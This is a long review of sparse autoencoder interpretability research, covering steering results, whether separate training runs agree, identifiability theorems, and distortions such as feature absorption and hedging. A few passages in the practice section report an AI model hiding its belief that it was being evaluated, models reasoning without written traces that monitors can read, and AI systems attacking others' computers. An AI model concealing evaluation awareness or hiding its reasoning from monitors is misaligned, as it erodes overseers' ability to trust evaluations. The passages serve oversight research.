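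Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2025. When it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, ordinary linear probes worked better than probes on SAE features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of requests. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

All of these tests start with a concept that someone has already named, and the supervised methods get labeled examples of it. The tests don't measure whether SAEs help people discover unexpected concepts. The results do count against the hope that SAE features are better than simple alternatives for known concepts. They are also modest evidence against the stronger claim that SAEs find the network's own units, since those units should have made at least some of these tasks easier.

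In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Dana Arad and colleagues (2025) responded to the steering results by distinguishing features that mainly detect something in the input from features that clearly affect the output. They found that few features do both well. Researchers had usually chosen features by the inputs that activated them. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold, making SAEs competitive with supervised methods. This supports using SAEs for steering, but it weakens the original case for them, which assumed that the same label would describe both when a feature fires and what it does.

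Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner found the same gap in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what MLP layers compute. Two features looked nearly identical, and both fired when the researchers asked a model for the color of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the codes computers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

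Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would steer the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. They scored the rankings from 0, for putting the right feature first, to 1, for putting it last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the inputs that activated each feature. The score improved to 0.381 when they added information about which later features each candidate influenced, and to 0.355 when they also included the words each candidate directly promotes. They chose these features because they were hard to tell apart, so the scores are little evidence about typical features, but they do show that a reasonable label can be a poor guide to what a feature does.

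### Practice in late 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a broader change of direction, away from ambitious reverse engineering and toward problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda argued for tasks on current models that give researchers a measurable test of progress.

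Anthropic still uses SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behavior, such as a model's awareness that someone is testing it. But across all its tokens, a short transcript can activate thousands or even millions of features, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson therefore averaged the model's activations over each turn of a conversation before training the SAE.

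For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the ordinary SAE's strongest features were about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged version had a feature for incorrect answers in number puzzles. A language model judging complete descriptions preferred the averaged features 77 percent of the time. However, it picked the right conversation turn out of ten 74 percent of the time from the averaged features and 95 percent from the ordinary ones. Which dictionary is better therefore depends on whether the user wants the general character of a conversation or its details.

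Other methods now compete with SAEs. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sparse code with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description.

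This method helped Anthropic's auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The method's training has a familiar weakness, which is that it rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward readable or faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly wanted to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact, now favors work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only a model's words may miss more. Another is that the company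 needs to investigate real incidents, including cases in which AI systems attacked other people's computers.

Lindsey's example of the first trend is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

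## Do sparse autoencoders have one right answer?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) a second time might produce a different list of features. Someone who steers a model with an SAE feature may not mind that another dictionary would have worked just as well, but the possibility matters more to someone who wants a complete list of what the model represents, for instance to check that none of it is dangerous.

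The uniqueness theorems for NMF don't apply to SAEs, because the theorems require a non-negative dictionary and an SAE's dictionary can have negative entries. An SAE's dictionary is also overcomplete, so one activation can have several codes, as with the red, green and blue arrows. If SAEs do have one right answer, sparsity and the data must determine it.

### Semi-NMF with a cost on activity

Semi-NMF shares the sign problem but not the overcompleteness problem, so it is an easier place to start. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which one form of semi-NMF recovers the sources that generated the data. The autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly from non-negative codes, and it can add a constant to each code to keep it from going negative. Among the solutions that do this, training picks the one with the smallest squared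 activity and squared weights.

Suppose two sources have directions at right angles, and the four combinations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally common. If each neuron encodes one source, its activity is 0 or 2, and the average squared activities of the two neurons add up to 4. If the neurons instead encode the sum and the difference of the sources, rescaled to length one, the total is 6. Separate neurons have the lower total, so the network recovers the sources. But if only one source is nonzero at a time, and the data are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the total is 3 for separate neurons and 2 for mixed ones, so the network mixes the sources.

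The general condition resembles the sufficiently scattered condition for NMF. The smallest convex shape around the source values must contain a certain ellipse, and the two may touch only along the axes. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square formed by the first data set but sticks out of the diamond formed by the second. The inner shape is always the same in the NMF condition, but here it depends on the data's covariance and on the angle between the sources' directions, and changing that angle can make sources recoverable or unrecoverable. Dorrell and colleagues proved that their condition is necessary and sufficient, which they believe is a first for semi-NMF.

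The result shows that the solution can be unique even with a free dictionary, provided that some penalty is lower for one candidate than for the others and the data have the right shape. It doesn't cover SAEs, because it assumes fewer sources than data dimensions, a linear encoder and a squared penalty instead of L1 or TopK.

### How sparsity could make an overcomplete dictionary unique

For overcomplete dictionaries, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a theorem from sparse dictionary learning. It applies to dictionaries that meet the spark condition, which means that no two different codes with at most k active elements produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries have the same size and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied data set exactly, using at most k elements per data point, they must be the same except for the order and scale of their elements.

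Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE toward meeting these requirements, since it fixes the number of active elements and minimizes the error. This could plausibly explain why TopK SAEs agree, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because real SAEs leave some error and the theorem requires an enormous data set. For a dictionary of 4,096 elements with 40 active at a time, the required number of data points has 195 digits. Fewer may be enough in practice. In a small test with 16 true features, their TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 data points, although the theorem requires about 940,000.

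### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two TopK SAEs trained on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 elements and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

They paired the elements of the two SAEs one to one by cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. An element counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of the elements were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 elements trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the elements in each had no match in any of the other eight.

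Many of the unmatched elements were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Elements that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but a single run evidently misses some readable features.

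This problem can go unnoticed when SAEs start from the same random seed. Another team found close matches between SAEs on neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection the team used had started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the agreement.

Song and colleagues replied that SAEs can be consistent if researchers choose the right design and settings. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 elements on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. When they paired decoder directions from different runs, the average similarity was 0.80. The earlier figure of 42 percent is the share of elements above a similarity threshold, so the two results are compatible. The dictionaries were also half the size of those behind the 42 percent figure, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries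 agree more. Song and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the highest agreement across three runs, so 0.80 is an achievable result rather than a typical one.

Their average also combines very different results for common and rare features. The rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. In experiments on artificial data, when the dictionary was too small for all the true features, a group of features that was twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many elements. This may explain the difference, because rare groups received too few elements and each run could represent them differently.

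Similar directions did tend to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' labels on a scale from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs with the least similar directions.

An SAE can find the true features even when separate runs agree poorly. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 elements for 80 artificial features, the similarity between the true features and their best matches was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was 0.77. With so many spare elements, several could match one true feature about equally well, and different runs ended up with different ones.

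Researchers disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK more consistent than five other designs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same sparsity. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, also found L1 more consistent than TopK, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, they compared only the elements that ranked highest on measures of peak activation, about 200 or 33 out of 66,000. Song and colleagues had tuned every design for agreement, which may explain some of the conflict.

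Even when many features differ between runs, those features may matter less than the ones that recur. In a large study of several models and SAE designs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

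Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features reflect something reproducible. Suppose a network represents compass headings as points in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with arrows for north, east, south and west, and another with arrows halfway between these. No arrow from one SAE would closely match an arrow from the other, although both had found the same plane. In this example, the network determines the plane but not which arrows an SAE uses to cover it.

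Features with similar directions could still have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched feature pairs have the same effect on the output, alongside how many point in similar directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

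### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Most of these comparisons are between dictionaries, but researchers who study a particular text look at the codes, which determine the features they see. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) showed that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

A small version of the argument uses four dictionary elements in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (7, 7) is 7 times the first element plus 7 times the second, and also 5 times the third plus 5 times the fourth. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore represent the same activation with completely different features. An L1 penalty would favor the second combination, because its coefficients add up to 10 instead of 14. TopK training with two active elements minimizes only the reconstruction error, which is zero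 for both.

The impossibility theorem extends this to any number of active elements, two or more. For each number, there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different elements on some inputs. The theorem does not show that training tends to produce such dictionaries. The constructed dictionary's elements all lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active elements, and a real SAE's simple encoder might not be able to compute the alternative codes. The theorem establishes only that different codes are possible, although Nelson and colleagues' abstract says they show theoretically that different runs are likely to give different dictionaries and codes.

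They then looked for a condition that rules out these cases, and adapted one from compressed sensing, the study of how to rebuild signals from few measurements. Take the elements that are active on either of two inputs, and let g be any list of coefficients for them. With a dictionary W of unit-length elements, the condition is

(1 − δ)‖g‖² ≤ ‖Wg‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖g‖²

for some δ below 1. If two codes rebuild the same activation, their difference g gives Wg = 0. The left side of the condition then forces g to be zero, so the codes must be identical. In the example above, the difference is (7, 7, −5, −5). Its squared length is 148 but Wg is zero, so the condition fails.

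The classical version, called the restricted isometry property, must hold for every possible set of active elements, and there are far too many sets to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for pairs of active sets that occur in the data. Researchers can estimate this approximate version on a trained SAE. For each element in a set, they add up its squared cosine similarities with the others, then average the totals. The average was 0.18 for an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, while 80 random directions in the same 768 dimensions would give about 0.10.

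But this estimate is an average, and the condition depends on the worst combination. Even those random directions would have a δ of roughly 0.75, so a low average does not mean that δ is small.

Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign, if they meet this condition and several others:

- Each element must appear in two active sets that have nothing else in common.
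- Any two elements must also appear in separate active sets that share no elements.
- The coefficients within each active set must vary enough to fill out the space that its elements span.
- The reconstruction error must be small on essentially every input.

The proof treats each active set as a flat patch that approximates some of the data. If both SAEs are accurate, each patch in one must lie close to a patch in the other. Two patches that share a single element meet along that element's direction, so matching the patches also matches the elements. Ge and Zou's algorithm for NMF similarly finds an element where faces of the cone meet.

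After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help translate the proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In the process, they found that their assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, so they strengthened it and repaired the proof.

The theorem holds only if the error is very small. For inputs of length one with 40 active elements, the error must be below about 1 percent of the input's length, even if the active elements are all at right angles to each other. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had errors of around 40 percent, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, though it does identify properties that could make SAEs agree.

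### Allowing negative codes

Nelson and colleagues suspected that non-negative codes cause some of the disagreement. An SAE without negative coefficients often needs two opposite elements to represent one direction. So they let TopK keep the 40 coefficients with the largest absolute values, positive or negative. They also tried adding a penalty based on their estimate, and then an encoder that refines its output over five steps.

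The artificial data were 768-dimensional vectors generated from 4,096 random elements. The table shows the average similarity of paired dictionary elements and the overlap of the active sets, which is the number of elements active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Artificial data: dictionary similarity | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error |
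|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative codes allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Same, with the penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Same, with the penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The jump from 0.61 to 0.94 on the artificial data is weaker evidence against non-negative codes than it looks, because the true codes there could be negative. An ordinary TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 elements to represent them, two for each true element, but it had only 4,096. The result shows that an SAE does badly when its assumptions don't fit the data. If the true codes had been non-negative, the ordinary SAE might well have scored higher.

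The results for Pythia-160M are more informative because nobody chose the signs in advance. Allowing negative codes raised the dictionary similarity only from 0.81 to 0.87, but it raised the overlap between the codes from 0.40 to 0.63. This means that two runs typically shared about 31 of their 40 active elements, up from about 23. The reconstruction became slightly worse, so a better fit can't explain the gain. On DINOv2, however, the overlap barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.524, so the benefit may depend on the model.

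The penalty and the better encoder show how much real activations differ from the artificial data. On that data, a slower search using the same dictionaries had already reached an overlap of 0.91, so the simple encoder was the bottleneck. The five-step encoder almost completely fixed this. On Pythia-160M, it gave the most accurate reconstruction but the least stable results. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly optimization, with runs getting stuck in different places.

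Negative codes may also make features harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues assume non-negative codes because the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent an entirely different concept. In one test, researchers removed a misleading correlation from a classifier by setting SAE elements to zero. Scores were lower with negative codes (0.33) than with ordinary TopK (0.38). Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favor ordinary TopK, where zero clearly means a feature is absent.

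### Theorems about recovering true features

Agreement between runs would not show that an SAE had found the features that generated the activations. Several theorems address recovering those features, but they assume that the features exist and have convenient properties.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a simple SAE with no offsets or L1 penalty, whose encoder and decoder use the same weights. They found that it generally fails to recover the true features. In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the network stores the last two in opposite directions. These two mostly cancel, so the SAE gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No method could recover both values from the activation, because it holds only the difference between them.

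Another example uses three directions 120 degrees apart, like the color arrows, with values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0, which doesn't rebuild the activation. A full search could have rebuilt it exactly with 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the encoder caused the failure to rebuild it. But those values aren't the true ones either, because equal amounts of the three features cancel out.

Cui and colleagues proved that the SAE recovers the true features, and that the solution is unique, when the features become so rare that almost every activation contains at most one. Uniqueness also requires that the dictionary have exactly as many elements as there are features, and that no two feature directions be less than 90 degrees apart. The last condition severely limits superposition, because a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions. For the 768-dimensional activations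 of Pythia-160M, the limit is 1,536 features, less than half the number of elements in Nelson and colleagues' dictionaries.

Chen and colleagues allow several features to be active at once. They assume that codes are non-negative, that each activation contains only a few features, that a feature has a reasonable strength when it appears, and that feature directions are nearly at right angles. They also limit how often any two features appear together, requiring the second to be present in far less than 1/√n of the activations that contain the first, where n is the number of features.

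Under these assumptions, any two dictionaries that explain the same data are nearly equivalent, except that one may split a feature of the other into several pieces. The theorem applies only to dictionaries that satisfy all the assumptions, so it doesn't rule out a different explanation of the data in which, say, features often appear together.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of their training method finds the true features if the features' directions are random and the SAE is wide enough. The limit on how often features can appear together is 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, that is about 6 percent, and recovery fell sharply as the rate approached it. With a million features, the limit would be 0.1 percent. Features in language probably exceed that often. When Claude 3 Sonnet completed the sentence about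 Kobe Bryant's state, features for Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles and California were all active. The Los Angeles feature must be active in far more than 0.1 percent of the cases where the Lakers feature is.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, started from the task the network learns, which is to classify inputs whose correct labels depend on hidden variables. If the classifier has exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, then non-negative activity and a penalty on energy make each neuron represent one variable, given some further assumptions about the data. This is close to Dorrell and colleagues' result for semi-NMF, and such a network would not need an SAE.

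Another of their theorems covers cases with more variables than neurons. If few variables are active at a time and the correct answers depend on them through a projection that meets the spark condition, the trained network preserves enough information to recover them. The theorem assumes that the mapping from variables to activations is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, recovery was nearly perfect when the mapping was known. When it wasn't, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one variable active at a time and fell as more became active.

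### Pure examples and real activations

These assumptions resemble separability, especially the version that requires a pure example of each element. Cui and colleagues require much more, because nearly every activation must be a pure example. But pure examples are less useful in an overcomplete dictionary. In separable NMF, an algorithm can recognize them because they aren't mixtures of other data points. In the four-element dictionary above, a pure example of (0.8, 0.6) is also a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an algorithm can identify it as pure only by preferring one active element to two.

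Nelson and colleagues require that, for each element, two active sets have only that element in common. Pure examples aren't needed, so the requirement is closer to Laurberg and colleagues' condition for NMF, that each of any two elements appear somewhere without the other. True features could easily fail Nelson and colleagues' requirement. If a network has features for dogs and for animals, the animal feature may be active whenever the dog feature is, so no two active sets would have only the dog feature in common.

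Researchers could test several of these assumptions on the codes of trained SAEs. They could count how often features appear together and look for the worst-conditioned pairs of active sets rather than the average. They could also compare the final losses of different runs. If one run had a clearly lower loss, the others probably got stuck, and better training might bring them into agreement. If runs reached nearly the same low loss with different dictionaries, the problem itself would have more than one good answer. Optimization probably explains at least some of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences they found to local optima, and their study and the one by Song and colleagues both found that agreement rose with longer training.

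Even if an SAE passes these tests, the results describe its codes, not the network's true features. For example, an SAE could learn a dog element that already includes the animal direction and leave its animal element off. Its codes would then meet Nelson and colleagues' requirement even if the true features did not. To test the assumptions about true features, researchers need networks whose features they know, or evidence from outside the factorization, such as the effects of changing a feature. Zhou and Klindt doubt that even this would be enough. They write that whether a true sparse process exists may be a question that "no amount of data or theory will settle".

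## How sparsity penalties shape the features

A sparsity penalty favors merging features that always occur together, even if the network represents them separately. The reconstruction error causes other distortions when the dictionary is too small or too few elements can be active at once.

### The cost of a labrador

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as two perpendicular unit vectors. A poodle activates only the dog vector and a labrador activates both, always at strength 1. If an SAE has one element for each vector, the L1 penalty is 1 for a poodle and 2 for a labrador.

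The SAE could instead keep the dog element and point the other element halfway between the two directions. A labrador is then √2 times this merged element, so its penalty falls to about 1.41. The dog element fires for poodles but stays off for labradors. Both dictionaries reconstruct every dog perfectly, so the L1 penalty favors the one with the merged element. An L0 penalty does too, since a labrador now needs one active element instead of two. An ordinary encoder can produce these codes by basing the dog element's activation on the dog strength minus the labrador strength.

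This is called feature absorption. Someone who looked at the dog element would see poodles, beagles and terriers, and might not notice that labradors were missing. The calculation uses only the activations, so the merged dictionary would have a lower sparsity penalty even if later layers relied on the dog direction for every labrador. The penalty is lower whatever the angle between the two directions, because two different unit vectors always add up to a vector shorter than 2.

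Absorption can also be partial. If some labradors activate the dog direction at strength 2, the merged dictionary represents them with 1.41 of the merged element and 1 of the dog element. The sparsity penalty is then 2.41 instead of 3, and the dog element fires at strength 1 when it should fire at 2.

Merging the dog and labrador directions into one element works because every labrador is a dog. If the network also used the labrador direction for the Labrador region of Canada, the merged element would also add some of the dog direction, which the SAE could not subtract because its coefficients can't be negative. The best reconstruction of the region would then have a squared error of 0.5.

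TopK training has no penalty term, and with two active elements it would not favor either dictionary. In a real SAE, however, merging frees an active element that can reduce the error elsewhere, so TopK creates much the same pressure to merge.

### The word "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first trained an SAE on artificial data with four true features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, it merged the two, as in the labrador example.

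They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words. A linear probe can read a word's first letter from the model's activations. One SAE had an element that seemed to fire on words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short", even though the model could name the word's first letter, and an element for the word "short" fired instead.

This second element pointed only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the first element's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the first element did. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than setting any other element to zero. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the element, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

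This evidence is better than the artificial example because it includes the model's behavior. The model used the S direction on "short" while the SAE's apparent feature for S was inactive, so the gap came from the SAE.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. They also found ordinary feature splitting, such as one element for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They considered this less of a problem because both elements are easy to find.

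Their absorption rates are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the main elements for the letter were completely off and one other element had a much larger effect than the rest. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several elements share the absorbed feature.

### A condition that optimal dictionaries must meet

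Dorrell extended the argument to dictionaries of any size, without assuming that the data come from sparse true features. The analysis covers ideal dictionary learning, which has no encoder, so the codes can take any non-negative values. The loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty, and each dictionary element has length one. Dorrell asked whether a small change to the codes could lower the loss. If so, the dictionary is not optimal, and training should move away from it.

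For dogs and labradors, the change subtracts a small multiple ε of the labrador coefficient from the dog coefficient and tilts the labrador element slightly toward the dog direction to keep the reconstruction the same. Let m be the labrador element's average coefficient and θ the angle between the two elements. The average dog coefficient falls by εm. The tilt makes the labrador element slightly too long, and rescaling it to length one raises its average coefficient by εm cos θ. The sum of the two average coefficients therefore falls by εm(1 − cos θ).

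The change has a cost if the labrador element ever fires while the dog element is off, because the dog coefficient would become negative there. To prevent that, one has to raise the dog coefficient on every input and let the offset b cancel the effect. The necessary increase is ε times the largest labrador coefficient that occurs while the dog element is off. The original pair is stable against this change only if the cost is at least as large as the saving:

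1 − cos θ ≤ max(h_labrador / m), over inputs where h_dog = 0

Dorrell's full condition covers all the other elements at once. For any element k, it is

(1 − cos θ_k1, 1 − cos θ_k2, …) ∈ conv{(h₁/m₁, h₂/m₂, …) : h_k = 0}

Here θ_kj is the angle between elements k and j, h_j is the coefficient of element j, and m_j is the average of h_j. The symbol conv stands for the smallest convex shape that contains the listed points. In words, whenever one feature is off, the others must vary over a wide enough range, and features that point in similar directions need more range at the low end and less at the high end.

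A labrador feature never fires while the dog feature is off, so the right side of the first inequality is zero. The inequality then holds only if the two elements are identical. Parent and child features are therefore unstable at every nonzero angle, which matches the labrador calculation.

Unrelated features easily satisfy the inequality. If a cat feature has a coefficient of 1 on 5 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05, so the ratio of its coefficient to its average reaches 20 while the dog feature is off. The left side of the inequality is at most 2.

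Mutually exclusive features are also usually stable, and Dorrell uses this to explain both splitting and absorption. Splitting replaces a general dog feature with one feature per breed. Absorption keeps a dog feature but limits it to breeds that have no feature of their own. Either way, no two of the features fire together. If an SAE has no general dog feature, that is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks one.

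### Opposite pairs and ever narrower features

The same theory explains why SAEs sometimes represent one quantity with two opposite elements. Suppose a network stores a quantity along a single direction, and the values −1, 0 and 1 are equally common. With one element and an offset at −1, the coefficients are 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. With two opposite elements and an offset at 0, the coefficients total 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3, so the L1 penalty favors the pair.

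Whether a quantity needs one element or a pair depends on how often it takes its extreme value. If it is −1 on 60 percent of inputs, 0 on 20 percent and 1 on 20 percent, a single element has an average coefficient of 0.6, while the average coefficients of a pair add up to 0.8. Dorrell proved that, for weak penalties, one element is enough when a quantity is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise the best solution generally needs a pair.

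This fits an earlier finding by Sun and colleagues, which Dorrell discusses. SAEs trained on Gemma 2 had features that fired on 10 to 50 percent of tokens and came in opposite pairs, and the pairs disappeared when the SAEs could use negative coefficients. Someone reading the labels of such a pair might conclude that the network represents two concepts when it represents one quantity that can be positive or negative.

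Merging goes further when the dictionary is very wide. It lowers the L1 penalty whenever an input uses two elements that point in different directions. With enough spare elements, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has one element for every direction in which data lie, measured from the offset. Only inputs very close to the offset need no element. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 elements on points arranged in a cross, and only four elements fired, one for each arm.

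Splitting therefore has no natural stopping point until each input direction has its own element. That limit resembles vector quantization, except that inputs in the same direction can share an element at different strengths. Actual SAEs are far from this limit, which could require nearly as many elements as the billions of activations in their training data.

### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell tested whether a public SAE satisfies the condition. The SAE has 24,576 elements and was trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The test used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the web text on which the SAE was trained. About 3,700 features fired on more than 0.5 percent of the tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Searches of larger groups, of up to 100 features, also found no violations, but they covered only a small share of the possible groups.

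Dorrell found violations when using the same SAE on other data, including French and German Wikipedia and computer code. One feature responded to foreign words inside English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". It fired almost everywhere on French text, so features for grammar words fired there only while it was on, although on English text they nearly always fired without it. Dorrell also found violating pairs at other layers of GPT-2, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4.

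The clean result on the training data is weaker evidence than 14 million pairs might suggest, because a pair can pass if the child fires strongly without its parent on just one token, and noisy features will often produce such a token. The violations on other data show that pairs can fail the test, but not that the penalty removed parent and child pairs during training. A better control would be an SAE designed to keep parent features, which ought to violate the condition even on its own training data.

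Dorrell acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, that it applies to ideal dictionary learning rather than any particular encoder, and that the tests covered only pairs and some larger groups.

### What happens when the dictionary is too small

Absorption requires enough elements for both the parent and the child. If the SAE has room for only one of them, the reconstruction error instead causes a single element to become a mixture of both, as *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes.

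Suppose one dog in five is a labrador and the SAE has a single element. If that element points along the dog direction, it reconstructs dogs of other breeds perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on each labrador. Tilting it slightly toward the labrador direction adds a small error on the other breeds and removes a larger one on labradors. Ignoring the offset, the best direction has about 0.24 units of labrador for every unit of dog, which lowers the total error by 24 percent. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these proportions and got nearly the same mixture.

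A stronger L1 penalty doesn't fix this, because a labrador is always a dog and the tilted element fires no more often than before. Dorrell similarly concluded from the theory that if an optimal dictionary has a dog element but no labrador element, the dog element must include some of the labrador direction.

Any correlation between features can cause hedging, not just a strict hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the element for one includes a negative amount of the other. Hedging could affect most SAEs, since even the largest leave out many concepts and few concepts in language are fully independent.

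To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 elements to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old elements contained pieces of the missing features, they should lose those pieces once the new elements represent those features. In one case, a new element learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old element that changed most along the new element's direction was one for "rel", an attribute that such links use.

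On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in small dictionaries but still occurred in the largest, which had 65,536 elements. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, so no dictionary size avoids both problems.

### What happens when too few elements can be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that a dictionary of the right size has a similar problem if its L0, the average number of active elements per input, is too low. They made artificial data from five features, with two active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved the dictionary away from the correct one, and the elements for the other four features each picked up some of the feature that tended to occur with them.

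In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, they set L0 to 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. They also proved that when L0 is too low, small steps away from the correct dictionary reduce the error. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in this test would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. The mixed-up Korean letters likewise had a lower error than the true ones.

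An L0 that was too high also produced mixtures, but many elements stayed correct. An SAE that started with a high L0 and moved gradually to the right value recovered the true features, but one that started too low did not fully recover.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, or whether a single right value exists. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary elements, which should be higher when many elements contain pieces of the same features. On artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and probes on the SAE also worked best around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers think most are too sparse.

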